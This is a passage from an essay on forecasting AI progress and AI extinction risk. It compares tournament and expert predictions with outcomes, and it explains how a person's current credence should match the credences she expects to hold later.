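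That is a good reason to read his arguments, but showing that events he calls certain nearly always happen would require a list of all his confident predictions, including the successes. Still, the failures matter for a claim of near-certainty in a way they wouldn't for a claim of 30%. If even two out of 20 such predictions fail, the next one should get a probability of about 90%, unless something about it is special.

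### Scoring forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts about the speed of AI progress can be checked, and most have underestimated it. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also forecast how well AI would do on three tests of mathematics, knowledge and reading by the middle of 2025, and whether it would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by then. The superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the AI specialists gave them 24.6%. For the Olympiad gold, which AI systems achieved in July 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

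Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including his own.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
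| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of AI researchers in December 2024) | September 2026 |

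Superforecasters and the public underestimated the most, AI experts did better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. But most people correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment or economic growth so far, and Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

One of Todd's explanations for his misses describes a clear case of misplaced moderation. In early 2025, AI had been improving faster for about a year, and nobody knew whether this would last. Todd often forecast the midpoint between the faster trend and the older one, and the faster trend continued. The midpoint was a reasonable single best guess if both trends were equally likely. But a forecaster who chose it on ten questions relied on the same assumption each time, so his misses are closer to one mistake than to ten.

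Forecasters can do well over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares median forecasts for the end of 2025 with results. The median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual best was 40.7%. The forecasts were also right for a test of AI research skills, but 20 percentage points too low for Cybench, a test of computer hacking.

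Underestimating AI progress is weaker evidence of underestimating AI risk than it seems, because progress mainly affects the first stage of the argument. If Bentham's Bulldog became certain that people would build superintelligence, his estimate of the risk would rise from 2.6% to 2.9%. If Carlsmith replaced his 65% for the first stage with certainty, his estimate would rise from 5.1% to 7.9%. Fast progress may also raise the later numbers by leaving less time for alignment research, but a forecaster has to argue for that separately, because scores on mathematics tests don't show whether a superintelligent AI would be friendly.

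The AI specialists' better forecasts are some reason to prefer their 3% to the superforecasters' 0.38%, since they evidently understood the technology better. But the two groups were about equally accurate across all the tournament's short-term questions, and judging AI risk takes more than knowledge of AI. Alexander (2026) raises a similar problem about AI forecasters in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, where he says researchers still have to find out how quickly the forecasters' accuracy declines as questions become more unusual, such as how one event would change the chance of another.

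Waiting won't settle the disagreement between the two groups either. One group puts the chance of reaching 2100 without an AI extinction at 99.62% and the other puts it at 97%, so survival would provide only 0.04 bits of evidence. Survival would count heavily only against people who were nearly sure of extinction. Someone who put the risk at 2.6% assigned survival about 20 times the probability assigned by someone who put the risk at 95%.

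### How much a person should expect to change her mind

Even without outcomes, we can check whether someone's credence fits her own expectations. Carlsmith noticed that many people became much more worried about AI after trying GPT-4, although they had already expected AI to improve. If they could have predicted that better AI would worry them, they should have been more worried beforehand.

A person's current credence should equal the average of the credences she might have later, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that the next model will be frighteningly capable. If it is, she would put the risk of doom at 50%, and otherwise at 10%. Her credence now should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. If she says 10% because the model doesn't exist yet, she is contradicting herself.

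The rule also limits the chance she can give to a large rise in her credence, just as it limits how often an election forecast should swing from 90% to 10%. Suppose her credence is p and she thinks there is a chance q that it will later rise x-fold. That possibility alone adds q × xp to the average of her possible future credences. The average must equal p, so q can't be more than 1/x. She should never give more than a 50% chance to her credence doubling, or more than a 10% chance to its rising tenfold.

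This test is demanding for extreme credences. Someone who shares Thorstad's estimate of one in five million should see at most one chance in 10,000 that her estimate will ever rise to 0.2%. Bentham's Bulldog, at 2.6%, should see at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 50%. The test applies equally to people who are nearly certain of doom. Someone at 99.99% should see at most a 1% chance of ever falling to 99%, while someone at 50% could end up almost anywhere. Holding an extreme credence therefore partly means predicting that no important surprises are coming, so a person who can easily imagine being surprised should hold a less extreme one.

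A person may still think her estimate will probably move in a particular direction. Carlsmith gives the example of someone in a boat who thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill her, so her risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile downstream will say so. She is therefore 80% sure that she will see no sign and raise her estimate to 10%. This is consistent, because there is also a 20% chance that her estimate will fall to zero. Someone who thinks superintelligence is likely but probably safe is in the same position. She can expect to become slightly more worried before she becomes less so, but she can't expect her estimate to jump to 50%.

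Surprising results justify larger changes. A forecaster who gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025 could in principle multiply her estimate of the risk by up to 43 when it happened, but only if she had thought all the danger lay in worlds where AI improved that fast. The result would not justify a large increase for someone who had expected it.

Carlsmith used this test on his own 5%. He had given a 65% chance that the relevant AI systems would be developed by 2070, which implied a risk of only about 8% if they were. When he imagined facing a machine that outperformed humans in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant, and concluded that his figure was too low. This conclusion depends on trusting his future reaction. A person with a phobia of flying knows that she will think a crash more likely once she is on the plane,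 but she shouldn't raise her estimate in advance. Carlsmith trusts his future self about AI because that self will have seen much more evidence, though he calls this trust a judgment call.
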